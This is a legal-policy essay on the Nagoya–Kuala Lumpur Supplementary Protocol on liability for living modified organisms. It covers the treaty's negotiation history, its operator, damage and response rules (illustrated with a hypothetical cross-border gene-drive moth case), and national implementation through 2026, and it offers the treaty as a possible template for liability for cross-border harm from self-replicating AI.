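# The Nagoya–Kuala Lumpur liability protocol as a template for cross-border AI harm

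## What the protocol is and how it was negotiated

The Nagoya–Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol on Liability and Redress ("the Supplementary Protocol") is a treaty about damage from genetically modified organisms that have crossed a national border. Each member state must require the operator, a person in control of the organism, to report significant damage to biodiversity, assess it, and prevent or repair it. Governments adopted the treaty in Nagoya, Japan, on 15 October 2010, and it entered into force on 5 March 2018.

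The comparison with AI rests on self-replication. A modified plant or microbe can reproduce after it leaves its developer's control. Its genes are then hard to recall, and damage may appear years later in a country where the developer has no office. A self-propagating AI, meaning a system that can copy itself onto other computers and keep running there without a person directing each step, would raise much the same questions about who has to clean up, and who pays if that person is abroad or bankrupt. Diplomats spent more than six years negotiating those questions for organisms.

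The legal term for the organisms is living modified organism, or LMO. *The Nagoya-Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol on Liability and Redress* (2011), an annotated reprint of the treaty, defines an LMO as a living organism with a new combination of genetic material obtained through modern biotechnology, where "living" means able to replicate genetic material. Insect-resistant maize seed is an LMO, but flour from the same maize is not, because it cannot grow. This distinction caused a great deal of trouble in Nagoya.

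Lawyers separate three kinds of liability. Suppose a modified grass, exported as seed, spreads through a wetland in the importing country. Under administrative liability, that country's environment agency orders the seed company to remove the grass, and no victim has to sue. Under civil liability, an organic farmer whose harvest is full of modified seed sues the company for lost income. Under state responsibility, the exporting state owes reparation because it broke international law, for example by hiding an escape it had a treaty duty to report. The Supplementary Protocol rests mainly on administrative liability. It has one loose article on civil liability and leaves state responsibility to general international law.

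### The question the Cartagena Protocol left open

The parent treaty is the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, which governments adopted on 29 January 2000 under the Convention on Biological Diversity. It governs the safe transfer, handling and use of LMOs. Before the first shipment of an LMO for release into the environment, for instance, the importing country must receive notice and agree.

The negotiators could not agree on what should happen if something went wrong despite the safety rules. *The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety* (Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity, 2003) traces the argument through successive drafts. At one point the text held seven options, ranging from no provision to full exporter liability for any damage. One included compulsory insurance and compensation funds. Most developed countries wanted no article on liability. Some pointed to the years that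 other liability treaties had taken, and others thought domestic product liability law was enough. Most developing countries replied that it made no sense to write safety rules and ignore the consequences of accidents, and some added that there was no general international law of liability to rely on instead.

In February 1999, at the last working session in Cartagena, Colombia, Kate Cook of the United Kingdom chaired the group that drafted Article 27. By then, many delegations accepted that they would not resolve the question of liability there, and they supported her proposal for an article that enabled later work. Article 27 required the parties, at their first meeting, to adopt a process for elaborating "international rules and procedures in the field of liability and redress", and to "endeavour" to finish within four years, rather than the six allowed in an earlier draft. It left open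 whether the rules would be binding and whether they would cover claims by victims.

### From Kuala Lumpur to Nagoya

The parties held that first meeting in Kuala Lumpur in February 2004 and set up a working group of legal and technical experts. Jimena Nieto of Colombia and René Lefeber of the Netherlands co-chaired it. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *5th Meeting of the Parties to the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety* (2010), the group met five times between May 2005 and March 2008, at first mostly to gather options. Negotiators had in mind accidents as varied as modified crops contaminating organic ones after an authorised planting, an escape from a shipment in transit, and damage following the import of a modified virus for laboratory tests.

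Two months before the deadline, the Co-Chairs moved the hardest bargaining into a smaller group, the Friends of the Co-Chairs. The fullest account of what followed is by Nijar and Gan (2012), in *Nagoya-KL Supplementary Protocol*. Both sat on Malaysia's delegation and relied largely on notes their own research centre took in the room, so they give Malaysia's reasoning in more detail than that of most other delegations. They report that the first Friends meeting cut the draft from 53 pages to 27.

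The parties met in Bonn in May 2008, at the deadline, and did not adopt a regime. They did agree on a compromise about its form: a binding supplementary protocol based on administrative liability, with one binding article on civil liability and non-binding guidelines to supplement that article. The African Group and Malaysia later reminded the other parties that they had accepted this only because it left room to develop civil liability further.

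The Friends then met four more times, in Mexico City in February 2009, Putrajaya in February 2010, Kuala Lumpur that June, and Nagoya that October. Africa, Asia-Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean had six seats each, and the European Union and Central and Eastern Europe had two each. Japan, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland also took part. The United States and Canada had not joined the Cartagena Protocol, so they could only observe, alongside industry bodies such as CropLife International and campaigners such as Greenpeace. The Nagoya session, planned for three days, ended at about two in the morning on 11 October, the day the full meeting of the parties opened. The parties adopted the treaty that Friday and named it after both cities, in recognition of the mandate and the negotiating sessions that Kuala Lumpur had hosted.

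### The disputes and how they ended

Developing countries initially held that Article 27 called for a binding civil liability regime, and Malaysia told the Friends that these countries had wanted no other approach. The African Group insisted on a mandatory provision, and Norway supported a binding one. The EU, Japan and New Zealand would not accept terms that forced states to harmonise their laws.

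Negotiators disagreed about enforcing foreign judgments, which matters because a farmer who wins in a local court gains little if the exporter's assets are all abroad. The African Group, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Mexico and Panama supported text under which parties would enforce one another's judgments, and those without laws for doing so would try to pass them. The EU, Japan and New Zealand would accept enforcement only as far as domestic law already allowed.

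The final article has no clause on foreign judgments. It is binding but requires little of states. Each party must aim to provide adequate civil liability rules for personal and material damage associated with damage to biodiversity, and it can comply by continuing to apply its existing general law. The Friends also dropped the guidelines, because time was short and few delegates saw much point in a non-binding text. Supporters of civil liability were left with a promise that the treaty's first review would examine how well the article works. The EU had opposed a stronger review clause, arguing that it would keep Article 27 "alive".

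An administrative scheme needs an operator, the person who receives the order. Brazil, China, India and Japan wanted this to be whoever had operational control at the time of the incident. Malaysia objected that if the damage came from an intrinsic quality of a seed, the seed's producer should bear the burden. The African Group and Norway wanted a list that named the developer, exporter, importer and others, and India asked for an explicit exclusion of farmers. In June 2010 delegates settled on any person in "direct or indirect control", with the list as examples from which domestic law could choose. At the same meeting, they debated whether to cover an "imminent threat" of damage. China, Cuba, Panama and Paraguay thought this lay outside Article 27, while the EU, Malaysia and South Korea thought that a regime unable to act on such a threat would fail. Delegates dropped the phrase and substituted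 a duty to act on a "sufficient likelihood" of damage.

**Financial security** is insurance, a guarantee or a fund that ensures money is available if damage occurs. By Malaysia's account, the demand began as a compulsory fund and was reduced to some kind of insurance, and by 2010 it was only a clause allowing each country to choose whether to require it. Brazil, Mexico, Paraguay and South Africa refused even that. Brazil argued that no insurer offered such cover, that a requirement would breach World Trade Organization rules, and that it would keep small and medium-sized firms out of biotechnology. Paraguay, which depended on farm exports, reported radical opposition from its private sector. South Africa pointed out that public bodies produced many of its modified crops with state money. Mexico worried that an insurer would cap its cover and so give a false sense of security about a risk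 that nobody could yet value.

The rest of the African Group, Malaysia, Bolivia, Peru, India, Ukraine and Norway were on the other side. Malaysia wanted assurance that the company, not the government, would pay for damage.

New Zealand and Switzerland observed that silence in the treaty would not have stopped any state from requiring insurance. Switzerland already required it, although it admitted that no company insured liability for LMOs. But the African Group held that its members could not exercise this right in practice unless the treaty reaffirmed it. The opponents were making trade arguments, and a small importing country might well expect to face them again outside the negotiations. After the Co-Chairs called in delegations one by one to reveal their bottom lines, the two camps agreed on a text. Parties "retain the right" to provide for financial security, consistently with their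 other international obligations, and the treaty's secretariat must study how it could work. The text gave importing countries a provision to cite in a trade dispute but did not guarantee them any money.

**Products of LMOs.** Delegates spent the entire last weekend on whether the treaty should cover materials made from LMOs. The Co-Chairs presented two cases. In the first, a country exports soy flour made from modified beans, which everyone agreed the Cartagena Protocol did not cover. In the second, a country exports live modified beans, the importing country kills and processes them, and the resulting material enters the food chain and damages biodiversity. Delegates disagreed about the second case because Article 27 covers damage "resulting from" the movement of LMOs, a phrase that can be read to include or exclude indirect damage.

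Most of the African Group, with Bolivia, Malaysia, Peru and South Korea, wanted the phrase "products thereof" in the article on scope. Their best argument was that the Cartagena Protocol's annex on risk assessment already covers processed materials that contain new, replicable genetic material, so if a country has to assess the risk from these materials, someone should be liable for any damage they cause. Brazil, Japan, Mexico, Paraguay, the Philippines and South Africa opposed including the phrase. Japan said that operators might have to trace products back to their origins at great cost, and that its own authority was not capable of doing so.

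Much of the debate was about what counts as replication. Mexico suggested covering only material "capable of replicating in the environment", since scientists can replicate almost anything in a laboratory. Bolivia answered that someone could take a fragment of DNA from a living modified organism, ship it, and insert it into another product abroad. The EU thought this would extend liability to gene sequences that were not viable. The Philippines preferred "naturally reproducing", which Namibia rejected as a new distinction with no basis in the parent treaty.

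Delegates could not agree on any wording, so late on the Sunday night they deleted the phrase and agreed to record their disagreement. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Report of the Group of Friends of the Co-Chairs* (2010) states that parties hold different understandings of whether Article 27 applies to processed materials. It adds that one of these understandings is that a party may apply the treaty to damage from these materials if there is a causal link to the LMO. Malaysia added this second point to an EU draft that had noted only the disagreement. Nijar and Gan treat the statement as part of the legal context for interpreting the treaty. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin concludes that an importer of modified wheat will be liable for damage from the flour if someone can show the link. The wording does not support that conclusion, because it also allows a country to take the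 opposite view.

Negotiators disagreed about who should pay for damage when nobody could identify the operator or the operator had no money left. The African Group, India, Malaysia and Norway wanted the state where the operator was based to cover the unpaid part of a claim. Unlike state responsibility, this would not depend on the state having done anything wrong. Mexico strongly opposed this. Another possibility was a collective fund, with contributions from governments or industry. Brazil thought a mandatory scheme would burden developing countries, and Japan and New Zealand disliked any mention of one because it implied that LMOs were inherently risky.

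In February 2010 delegates moved the question of supplementary compensation out of the treaty and into the decision that would accompany it. That decision provides that "additional and supplementary compensation measures" may address costs that remain uncovered, but it creates no fund and names no contributors. It also takes note of private-sector initiatives, which included the Compact, a contractual compensation scheme that six large biotechnology companies had drawn up.

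### A filled gap or a retreat

The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported two opinions among participants leaving Nagoya. Some thought the parties had supplied the last missing piece of the Cartagena Protocol in a form that states might ratify. Most earlier treaties on environmental damage relied on civil liability, and many, including the liability protocol on hazardous waste, had not entered into force. An administrative scheme was at least a different approach. Others saw the result as a "diluted compromise" of an agreement that negotiators had already watered down. It also favoured countries with the money and expertise to measure damage to biodiversity, which are generally not the countries that had asked for protection.

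The critics have the better case on content. Compulsory insurance was reduced to a right to require insurance, which states already had. The fund was left as a possibility for later, and the civil regime was reduced to an article that existing law can satisfy. Some of the resistance came from developing countries too. Brazil, Mexico, Paraguay and South Africa fought hardest against financial security, while Norway, a rich country, sided with Malaysia. Leaders of the developing-country groups complained during the talks that their numbers were shrinking, as more governments came to see modified crops as part of their own farm policy.

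The fallback was also weaker than the critics' comparison suggests. In their foreword to the record by Nijar and Gan, Lefeber and Nieto recall that some participants had expected only voluntary guidelines, and that Nijar forcefully rejected the idea, pointing out that Article 27 called for "rules and procedures", not "guiderules". A binding duty on states to make operators repair damaged ecosystems was a real gain over guidelines, though it did much less for the farmer with the contaminated harvest.

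## How liability works under the protocol

The liability rules in the United Nations' *Nagoya – Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol* (2010) run from the definitions in Article 2 to civil claims in Article 12. A seed exporter has no duties under these rules until a country's own law imposes them. A state can rely on its existing law if that law already contains the required elements, according to *Core Obligations*, a checklist from the secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity.

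An invented case makes the rules easier to follow, and also shows where they run out.

A gene drive is a genetic change that spreads itself through a wild population. An ordinary gene passes to about half of an animal's offspring, but a gene drive copies itself onto the matching chromosome, so nearly all of them inherit it. Suppose a company in Country C builds a drive that makes female cabbage moths sterile. It ships eggs to a public research institute in Country A. The institute has a government permit and releases the moths to protect local farms. Two years later, the moths have flown into Country B, which nobody consulted. They interbreed with a rare native moth that is the only pollinator of a wetland orchid, and both the native moth and the orchid start to disappear. Countries A and B are parties to the Supplementary Protocol, but C is not.

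The case is still hypothetical, because nobody had yet released this kind of gene drive in the wild, according to *Risks associated with CRISPR homing gene drive* (Courtier-Orgogozo, 2025).

### Which movements the treaty covers

The moth is a living modified organism (LMO). The parties to the Cartagena Protocol set up a group to write guidance on LMOs with engineered gene drives, particularly mosquitoes. That group produced the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Report of the Ad Hoc Technical Expert Group on Risk Assessment* (2024). The parties welcomed the voluntary guidance in October 2024, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Biosafety Technical Series 07*.

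Under Article 3, the treaty applies to damage from living modified organisms (LMOs) that originate in a transboundary movement. It covers LMOs whether they are meant for food, feed or processing, for contained use in places such as laboratories, or for release into the environment. If the movement was intentional, the treaty covers damage from any authorised use. It also covers unintentional and illegal movements. Coverage is less clear when an importer has permission only for laboratory work and releases them anyway, because the movement was intentional and lawful but the use was not authorised.

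The moth's flight into B is also hard to classify. Nobody sent it there, but anyone who releases a flying insect with a self-spreading gene near a border can expect it to cross. *Self-Spreading Biotechnology and International Law* (Beck, 2022) discusses whether a "likely" movement should count as an intentional one. If it does, the Cartagena Protocol's rules on prior notice and consent apply, and ignoring them could make the movement illegal. The classification makes little difference to liability, since Article 3 covers both unintentional and illegal movements.

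The treaty also covers damage in A, because the eggs came from C. If the institute had built the moth itself, the treaty would cover harm in B but not in A, where the harm would be a domestic matter. The treaty does not cover damage on the high seas or in the territory of a non-party. But B's law must also apply to organisms that arrive from non-parties, so B could use the same rules even if A had never joined.

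Article 3 also limits the treaty to movements that started after it entered into force for the receiving country. This limit is easy to apply to a cargo of maize. But if B had joined after the first moths arrived, the text would support either the institute's argument that the movement had already started or B's answer that new moths cross every summer.

### What counts as damage

Article 2 defines damage as an adverse effect on the conservation and sustainable use of biodiversity, "taking also into account risks to human health". The effect must be measurable or otherwise observable, and it must be significant.

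The treaty's definition of damage leaves out much of what people would ordinarily call damage. *Review of Issues, Instruments and Practices Relevant to Liability and Redress* (Yifru, Garforth and Scarone, 2012) reprints exercises that the secretariat used to train officials. In one, a company develops a modified plant that tastes like cocoa, chocolate makers stop buying real cocoa, and cocoa farmers abroad lose their livelihoods. The farmers have no claim under the treaty's definition because their loss came through the market rather than through harm to biodiversity.

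The protocol is less clear about illness. Nijar and Gan record that the EU, Malaysia and the African Group wanted effects on health to count on their own, while Colombia, Japan and New Zealand wanted them to count only when they follow from harm to biodiversity. The compromise refers to health effects "in the context of the Protocol", which does very little to settle the dispute. The safer reading is that illness can make ecological harm significant but doesn't count without it, though the wording is loose enough for a country to go further in its own law.

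Four factors help to decide whether an effect is significant:

- whether the change is long-term or permanent, meaning that nature will not repair it within a reasonable time
- how far the components of biodiversity have changed, in quality or quantity
- whether they have become less able to provide goods and services
- the extent of any harm to human health

The list of factors is introduced by "such as", so an authority may consider others, although Brazil had wanted a closed list. The African Group failed to keep a further factor on locally and regionally important biodiversity, which would have helped B's claim over the orchid. B probably doesn't need it, because a drive that sustains itself in the wild is close to a textbook case of permanent change. Damage would be harder to establish if the drive had spread only among B's cabbage moths, with no visible ecological effect. Mexico argued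 in the negotiations that gene flow is natural and not damage in itself. But the parent Convention counts diversity within a species as biodiversity, so B could reply that the loss of the wild genes is itself an adverse effect.

To show that something has changed, an authority normally needs a baseline, a record of how things were before. The treaty asks for scientifically established baselines "wherever available", and these should allow for natural variation and other human causes. B has never surveyed its native moth, but it could still show damage because "otherwise observable" harm is enough. Its authority could use naturalists' notes or compare the wetland with one that the drive has not reached. Without a survey, though, the institute could argue that the moth was already in decline.

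Even when a baseline exists, it may be too old to show what caused the damage. In another of the secretariat's exercises, a 1980 survey shows a lake full of fish. Five companies receive fishing licences in 1992. By 2010 the stocks have collapsed, and every fish that scientists test contains modified bacteria from a nearby laboratory. The survey predates commercial fishing by twelve years, so comparing it with the 2010 stocks cannot show how much of the decline is due to fishing rather than the bacteria.

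### The operator and the causal link

An operator is anyone in "direct or indirect control" of the LMO, and domestic law determines who qualifies. The treaty's examples are the developer, producer, supplier, exporter, importer, carrier, permit holder, notifier, and whoever put the organism on the market.

"Control" fits a gene drive badly, because two years after the release nobody controls the moths in any ordinary sense. Delegates saw a version of this problem. Bolivia objected that a narrower phrase, "operational control", would exclude gene flow, which is intrinsic to the organism. Switzerland wanted to reach permit holders who had already sold the product. Japan thought the operator had to be someone capable of taking the response measures. The final wording favours Bolivia and Switzerland, and the list of examples also helps, since a developer remains the developer wherever its insects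 spread. A country that copied the phrase about control into its law without the list would invite the argument that a gene-drive case has no operator.

If B's law uses the full list, both the company (as developer, producer and exporter) and the institute (as importer and permit holder) could count as operators. Article 5 refers to the "operator or operators", so B's authority can order both to act, but the treaty has no rule for dividing the work or the cost between them. Article 9 preserves any right of recourse an operator has against others, so an institute that paid for everything could seek a share from the company if their contract allowed it.

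The party chosen can also be badly placed to bear the liability. In one exercise that Yifru and colleagues reprint, a farmer with an import permit buys modified coffee seed online, and the plants contaminate wild coffee across a whole region. The farmer is both importer and permit holder, so a country whose law names only those two would send the order to the farmer and not the seed company. In the negotiations, New Zealand argued against excluding all farmers because large-scale ones might sometimes have to be held liable.

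Article 4 requires a causal link between the damage and the LMO itself, established "in accordance with domestic law". Delegates removed references to transport, transit, handling and use, so B does not have to show which step in the moth's history went wrong. Laboratory tests can find the drive's DNA in the native moths, but it is much harder to prove that the drive caused the decline, rather than a dry decade or a new pesticide. B's law sets the standard of proof the authority must meet.

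### The duty to respond

Article 5 gives both the operator and the authority duties when damage occurs. The operator must immediately inform the authority, evaluate the damage and take appropriate response measures. The authority must identify the operator that caused the damage, make its own evaluation, and determine which measures the operator should take. The second evaluation is a sensible precaution because an operator has an incentive to underestimate its own clean-up bill.

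The operator must also act before any damage occurs if relevant information, such as a scientific study or an entry in the Cartagena Protocol's online Biosafety Clearing-House, indicates a "sufficient likelihood" of damage without timely measures. This is probably the most valuable rule in the treaty for a gene drive, because when the first modified moths turn up in B's traps, the native moths are still plentiful and an insecticide barrier might work. But the treaty does not define "sufficient", and an operator facing a large bill will argue that a few moths in a trap are not enough.

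Response measures are "reasonable actions" to prevent, contain or reduce damage, or to restore biodiversity. To restore biodiversity, the operator should first try to return it to its earlier condition or the nearest equivalent. If the authority determines that this is impossible, the operator can replace what was lost with other components of biodiversity, for the same use or a different one, on the same site or elsewhere.

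The campaign group Third World Network warns that nobody can recall or reverse a gene drive that goes wrong. In that case B could not get its wetland back, because the drive would sterilise the descendants of any native moths the operator reintroduced. A second gene drive designed to overwrite the first might help, but it would be another LMO release with its own risks. The remaining option is a substitute, such as paying to protect a different wetland, which counts as restoration under the treaty's definition. Bolivia complained during the talks that replacing lost biodiversity was technologically impossible, and no article sets a monetary value for a species that is permanently lost.

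The operator can also try to avoid restoration by arguing that it would cost too much. Japan and New Zealand wanted to limit restoration to what was "technically and economically feasible". Mexico answered that this would make it possible to do nothing, and Malaysia thought it was already implicit that restoration had to be reasonable. The final text omits the phrase but keeps "reasonable", so the institute can still argue that decades of trapping would be disproportionate.

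If the operator fails to act, the authority may carry out the measures itself and recover the cost, including the cost of evaluating the damage. States must give the authority this power, but the treaty does not oblige the authority to use it, so a government short of money could leave the wetland as it is.

The protocol gives the operator some protection. The authority "should" give reasons for its decisions and notify the operator of them. The Convention on Biological Diversity lists reasoned decisions among the core obligations, which is stronger than "should". Domestic law "shall" provide remedies, including the opportunity for administrative or judicial review. *The 2010 Nagoya-Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol* (Telesetsky, 2011) explains this requirement as an answer to fears that authorities would exceed their powers over private operators. An appeal does not prevent the authority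 from taking measures in appropriate circumstances, unless domestic law provides otherwise. If a country let appeals suspend measures against a fast-breeding insect, the wetland would probably be lost before a court heard the case.

All of this depends on the authority being able to enforce its orders against the operator. B's authority can address an order to the institute in A and the company in C, but neither has staff or property in B. The treaty does not require A to enforce B's order or to help B collect the money. It also does not specify which party's authority should act when the operator and the damage are in different countries. Arguably, A must order its own institute to repair the harm in B, since Article 3 covers damage within the jurisdiction of any party. But A's institute cannot start trapping moths in B without B's permission, and the treaty has no procedure for the two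 authorities to coordinate. C is not a party, so it has no obligations under the treaty. Beck concludes that international law is not yet equipped for self-spreading biotechnology, and on cross-border enforcement that conclusion seems right.

So B will probably pay for the measures itself and hold a claim that it cannot collect. The Convention on Biological Diversity presents the scheme as a way to apply the polluter-pays principle, but here the country that suffered the pollution pays. *The Legal Significance of the Nagoya-Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol* (2012), a paper by Lefeber, who had co-chaired the negotiations, argues that states accept, through the treaty, the responsibility that comes with consenting to import LMOs. That justification does not fit this case well, because B never gave consent.

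### What a country may add or limit

Articles 6 to 10 mostly set out what countries may do. A country may exempt operators in cases of force majeure, acts of God, war and civil unrest, and may add any other exemption it chooses. B's law could excuse an operator that had complied with its permit, or one that caused harm that scientists could not have foreseen, and the institute might well qualify on both grounds. Telesetsky warns that exporting countries outside the treaty could press parties to exempt particular organisms, but suggests that the clause may have been politically necessary because the treaty allows no reservations.

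Article 7 lets a country set time limits and choose when they begin. When harm develops slowly, the start date can decide the case. In the lake exercise, the laboratory stopped dumping its waste in 1995, and officials noticed the collapse in 2010. A ten-year limit running from the last discharge would have expired five years before anyone knew there was a problem.

Article 8 permits financial limits, but only on "the recovery of costs and expenses related to response measures". Read literally, a cap limits what the authority can claim back, but not the measures the operator must take. An operator that waited for the authority to step in could then pay less than one that obeyed.

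Despite the effort delegates spent on it, the right to require financial security under Article 10 is of little use to B. A government can demand insurance from an importer as a condition of a permit, but nobody applied to B for one.

### Strict or fault-based liability

Liability is strict if a person must answer for damage whether or not they were careless, and fault-based if someone must prove carelessness or intent. The treaty has no general rule on which applies.

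The protocol is better read as imposing strict liability for response measures. Article 5 requires damage, an operator and a link to the organism, and does not mention fault. Paraguay proposed defining the operator based on intention, recklessness or negligence, and the Philippines preferred "operator at fault". Nijar and Gan record both proposals, but neither appears in the final text. In later academic work, Nijar counted strict liability among the merits of the administrative approach.

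Telesetsky emphasises that the treaty lacks a single strict standard for damage from LMOs, like those in treaties on nuclear energy, space objects and hazardous waste. Several developing countries and campaign groups sought one, but negotiators dropped the issue. This is compatible with reading Article 5 as strict, because Article 12 expressly lets each country choose between strict and fault-based liability when it develops civil liability law. Even for response measures, a strict standard is only the default. A country can use Article 6 to exempt careful operators, and Article 5 lets it define situations in which an operator need not bear the costs. Depending on B's law, an institute that had followed every condition of its permit might owe B a full clean-up or nothing.

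### Claims against states and claims by victims

Article 11 leaves the rules on state responsibility as they were, so the treaty neither makes A liable for whatever its institute does nor shields A from the consequences of its own wrongdoing. Without the clause, A might have argued that the treaty had replaced those rules. B can therefore bring a separate claim against A, but it would have to show that A broke an international obligation as well as that damage occurred. A might have done so by approving the release without assessing the risk to its neighbours, or by failing to notify B once it knew that the moths were likely to cross the border and do serious harm. Because the institute is a public body, B might also argue that the release was an act of the state itself.

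Article 12 covers victims' claims, and a country can satisfy it with its existing general law. The victim's loss must be "associated with" damage to biodiversity. A guide in B who made a living from orchid tours has such a loss. An organic cabbage grower who loses certification because modified moths are in the crop may not, if the moths have done no ecological harm in that district. Only if B chooses to develop new civil liability law must it address, as appropriate, the damage covered, the standard of liability, who should bear it and who may sue. If B keeps its old law, the guide may have to prove that the institute was careless. Even if the guide wins in B's courts, the Supplementary Protocol does not require A to enforce the judgment.

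## How far the protocol has been applied

Countries that join the Supplementary Protocol may be slow to pass the laws it requires, or may pass them and never issue an order to an operator. Membership is modest. Progress on legislation looks better, at least on paper, but very little has been published on whether countries use these laws.

### Joining

The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Parties to Nagoya* lists 55 parties as of March 2026: 54 states and the European Union. Only parties to the Cartagena Protocol may join, and there were 173 of those in February 2026, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 16–19 February 2026* (2026). So just under a third of those eligible have joined.

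The protocol had 41 parties when it took effect in March 2018 and now has 55. In January 2022, when it had 49, the United Nations counted 37 other parties to the Cartagena Protocol that reported having a national process for joining. Six countries joined over the next four years: Belgium, Nigeria, Peru, Malawi, Ukraine and Malta. Sixteen others signed in 2011 or 2012 but have not ratified. Membership is concentrated in Europe. The EU and 23 of its member states account for 24 of the 55 parties, and no Pacific island country has joined.

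The United States, Brazil, Argentina and Canada, which have long grown the most modified crops, have not joined the liability protocol. Brazil signed it in March 2012 but has not ratified it. The other three cannot join unless they become parties to the Cartagena Protocol. India is the main big grower that has joined. China, Paraguay and South Africa, which also grow modified crops, have not signed.

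Malaysia has also not signed, although its capital is in the treaty's name and its delegation argued for stronger rules on almost every point. Bolivia, which often took the same side, has not joined either. Mexico opposed compulsory insurance and making states cover what their operators failed to pay, but it was the third country to ratify. Governments' negotiating positions did not reliably predict whether they would join. Mexico may have found the weakened text acceptable, while Malaysia had less reason to want it.

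Members' laws still apply to organisms from exporting countries that have not joined the protocol, but the treaty does not require those countries' governments to act against their own companies, even though they are best placed to do so.

### National law

The United Nations analysis of January 2022 drew on national reports from 44 of the 49 parties. Some questions went only to countries that had answered yes to an earlier one, and some countries skipped questions, so the totals vary by question.

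| What parties reported | Parties | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| All necessary measures in place | 27 | 44 |
| Law requires response measures after damage | 35 | 44 |
| Law defines "operator" | 31 | 36 |
| Operator must inform the authority, evaluate the damage and respond | 28 | 35 |
| Competent authority identified | 38 | 44 |
| Authority has all the powers the treaty describes | 30 | 38 |
| Financial security measures in place | 13 | 44 |
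| Laws or court rulings recognise civil liability for LMO damage | 24 | 42 |

Of the 17 parties without full measures, seven had partial ones, five had only drafts and five had nothing. The analysis called the overall rates "encouraging" for a treaty in force for less than four years.

That seems fair, with some reservations. The figures are governments' descriptions of their own laws, and much of that law probably predates the treaty. The EU's Environmental Liability Directive of 2004 already required operators to prevent and repair certain environmental damage, including damage from the release of genetically modified organisms. An EU member could therefore report full measures without passing a new law. The treaty allows this, but it makes the 27 a weak measure of the treaty's effect.

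The detailed answers also show gaps that would matter in a real case. Five countries had laws on response measures but did not define the operator, so an authority there might have to argue about who should receive an order before issuing one. In three others, the operator only had to inform the authority and did not have to clean up any damage.

Thirty-eight parties had identified a competent authority to receive reports of damage, but by 27 January 2022 only three had registered one in the Biosafety Clearing-House, the treaty's online database, along with two non-parties. A foreign seed company that had to report damage "immediately" would not have found most of the authorities there. But the secretariat had invited parties to publish these details only seven weeks earlier, so the low figure makes the problem look worse than it was.

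More parties have registered since, but some still have not. The parties welcomed the additional entries in an October 2024 decision, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Nagoya-Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol on Liability and Redress* (2024), and reminded the rest to designate an authority and publish its details. As they had in 2022, they noted "with regret" how few Cartagena parties had ratified. They also regretted, for the first time, that only a few governments had sent information on how they ensured that money would be available for repairs.

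### Who would pay: the financial security study

The 2010 compromise on financial security included a promise of a study, which a consultant commissioned by the secretariat completed in 2021. That study, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Study on Financial Security Mechanisms*, compares four ways to ensure that money is available when an ecosystem needs repair.

Insurance does badly in the comparison, and the study concludes that insurers are unlikely to cover operators for damage that LMOs cause to biodiversity. To set a fair premium, an insurer has to estimate how likely damage is and how large it could be. There is too little data on either for LMOs, so insurers tend to charge very high premiums or refuse cover. They also need many customers to spread the risk across. Potential victims can't easily buy the cover instead, as a homeowner insures a house against fire, because biodiversity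 generally has no individual owner.

An operator that self-insures relies on its own assets to cover losses. This costs little until something goes wrong, and it gives the operator a strong reason to be careful, since it cannot pass the loss to anyone else. But if the operator goes bankrupt, the money may disappear too. Someone therefore has to check the operator's solvency, which many developing countries are not equipped to do. Only large companies can afford to self-insure.

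In a risk pool, several operators agree to share losses. They can pay after the damage occurs, so nobody has to calculate a premium in advance. Members also have a reason to monitor one another because they share the cost of each other's mistakes. Pools work best with a limited number of similar members who understand the technology better than an outside insurer would. The study suggests that a small group of large companies could fund a worldwide pool to cover damage in developing countries.

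A compensation fund can pay even when the operator is insolvent or nobody can identify it. One or more governments usually have to set up the fund. If taxpayers finance it, operators have less incentive to prevent damage. Such funds also often pay fixed sums, which may not cover the cost of the damage.

The study largely supports Brazil's argument in the negotiations that no insurer offered such cover. That is hard to reconcile with the national reports, in which six parties said they had mandatory insurance for damage from LMOs. Perhaps those countries accept a general liability policy that would pay little for a ruined wetland, or perhaps few companies have ever had to buy cover. Ten parties asked for evidence of a secure source of funds, which is easier to provide, and five had government schemes. In a December 2022 decision, the parties asked governments with such measures to describe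 them and reminded one another of the polluter-pays principle. The regret in 2024 was about the response to that request.

### The companies' own scheme

The Compact, the contractual scheme the biotechnology industry offered during the negotiations, comes closest to what the study described as feasible. BASF, Bayer, Dow, DuPont, Monsanto and Syngenta founded it, though mergers have since reduced the six companies to four. Each member promises to repair or pay for damage to biodiversity caused by its own organism.

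Only a state can make a claim. It submits evidence of significant, measurable damage and of a causal link to the company's product. If the company disputes the claim, the case goes to binding arbitration under the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague.

For a country like B in the gene-drive example, with a damaged wetland and an operator abroad, the Compact has one clear advantage over the treaty. The company has agreed in advance to accept the arbitrators' decision, so B would not need to find assets within its own borders or persuade a foreign court to enforce an order. But the Compact does not bind a public research institute or a start-up that never joined, either of which could plausibly develop a gene drive. It also offers nothing to a farmer with a contaminated harvest. And B would have to prove its case to the arbitrators, on terms the companies drafted, before anyone had to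 pay. Under the treaty, B's own authority could issue an order first.

### The effectiveness review

Article 13 of the Supplementary Protocol provides for a review of its effectiveness five years after entry into force, if parties have supplied information that calls for one. The five years ended in March 2023. The first review must cover financial security and civil liability, the two subjects on which developing countries had conceded most. In December 2022 the parties made this review part of the fifth review of the Cartagena Protocol, which the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Annotated provisional agenda* (2026) confirms was due in 2026.

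The evidence was to come from the fifth national reports. By the deadline of 28 February 2026, 129 of the 173 Cartagena parties had submitted theirs, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *Global Biodiversity Framework*. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Fifth assessment and review of the effectiveness of the Cartagena Protocol* sets out three percentages by which the secretariat would measure progress on the Supplementary Protocol: the share of Cartagena parties that have joined, the share of members with the necessary measures in place, and the share of members that have reported. These indicators are useful for tracking paperwork, but they cannot show whether the treaty is effective, because a country where an authority had ordered ten clean-ups would score the same as one where it had never opened a case.

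Governments discussed the review in Nairobi in August 2026. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 27 July* (2026) describes a long debate about laboratories, funding and national reports, with little about liability. The recommendation it summarises encourages more countries to join the Supplementary Protocol. Vanuatu, speaking for the Pacific island states, asked for a funded programme to help them do so, and for a substantive review of the Supplementary Protocol at the sixth assessment "rather than a further deferral". This wording suggests that the Pacific states did not consider the current review substantive.

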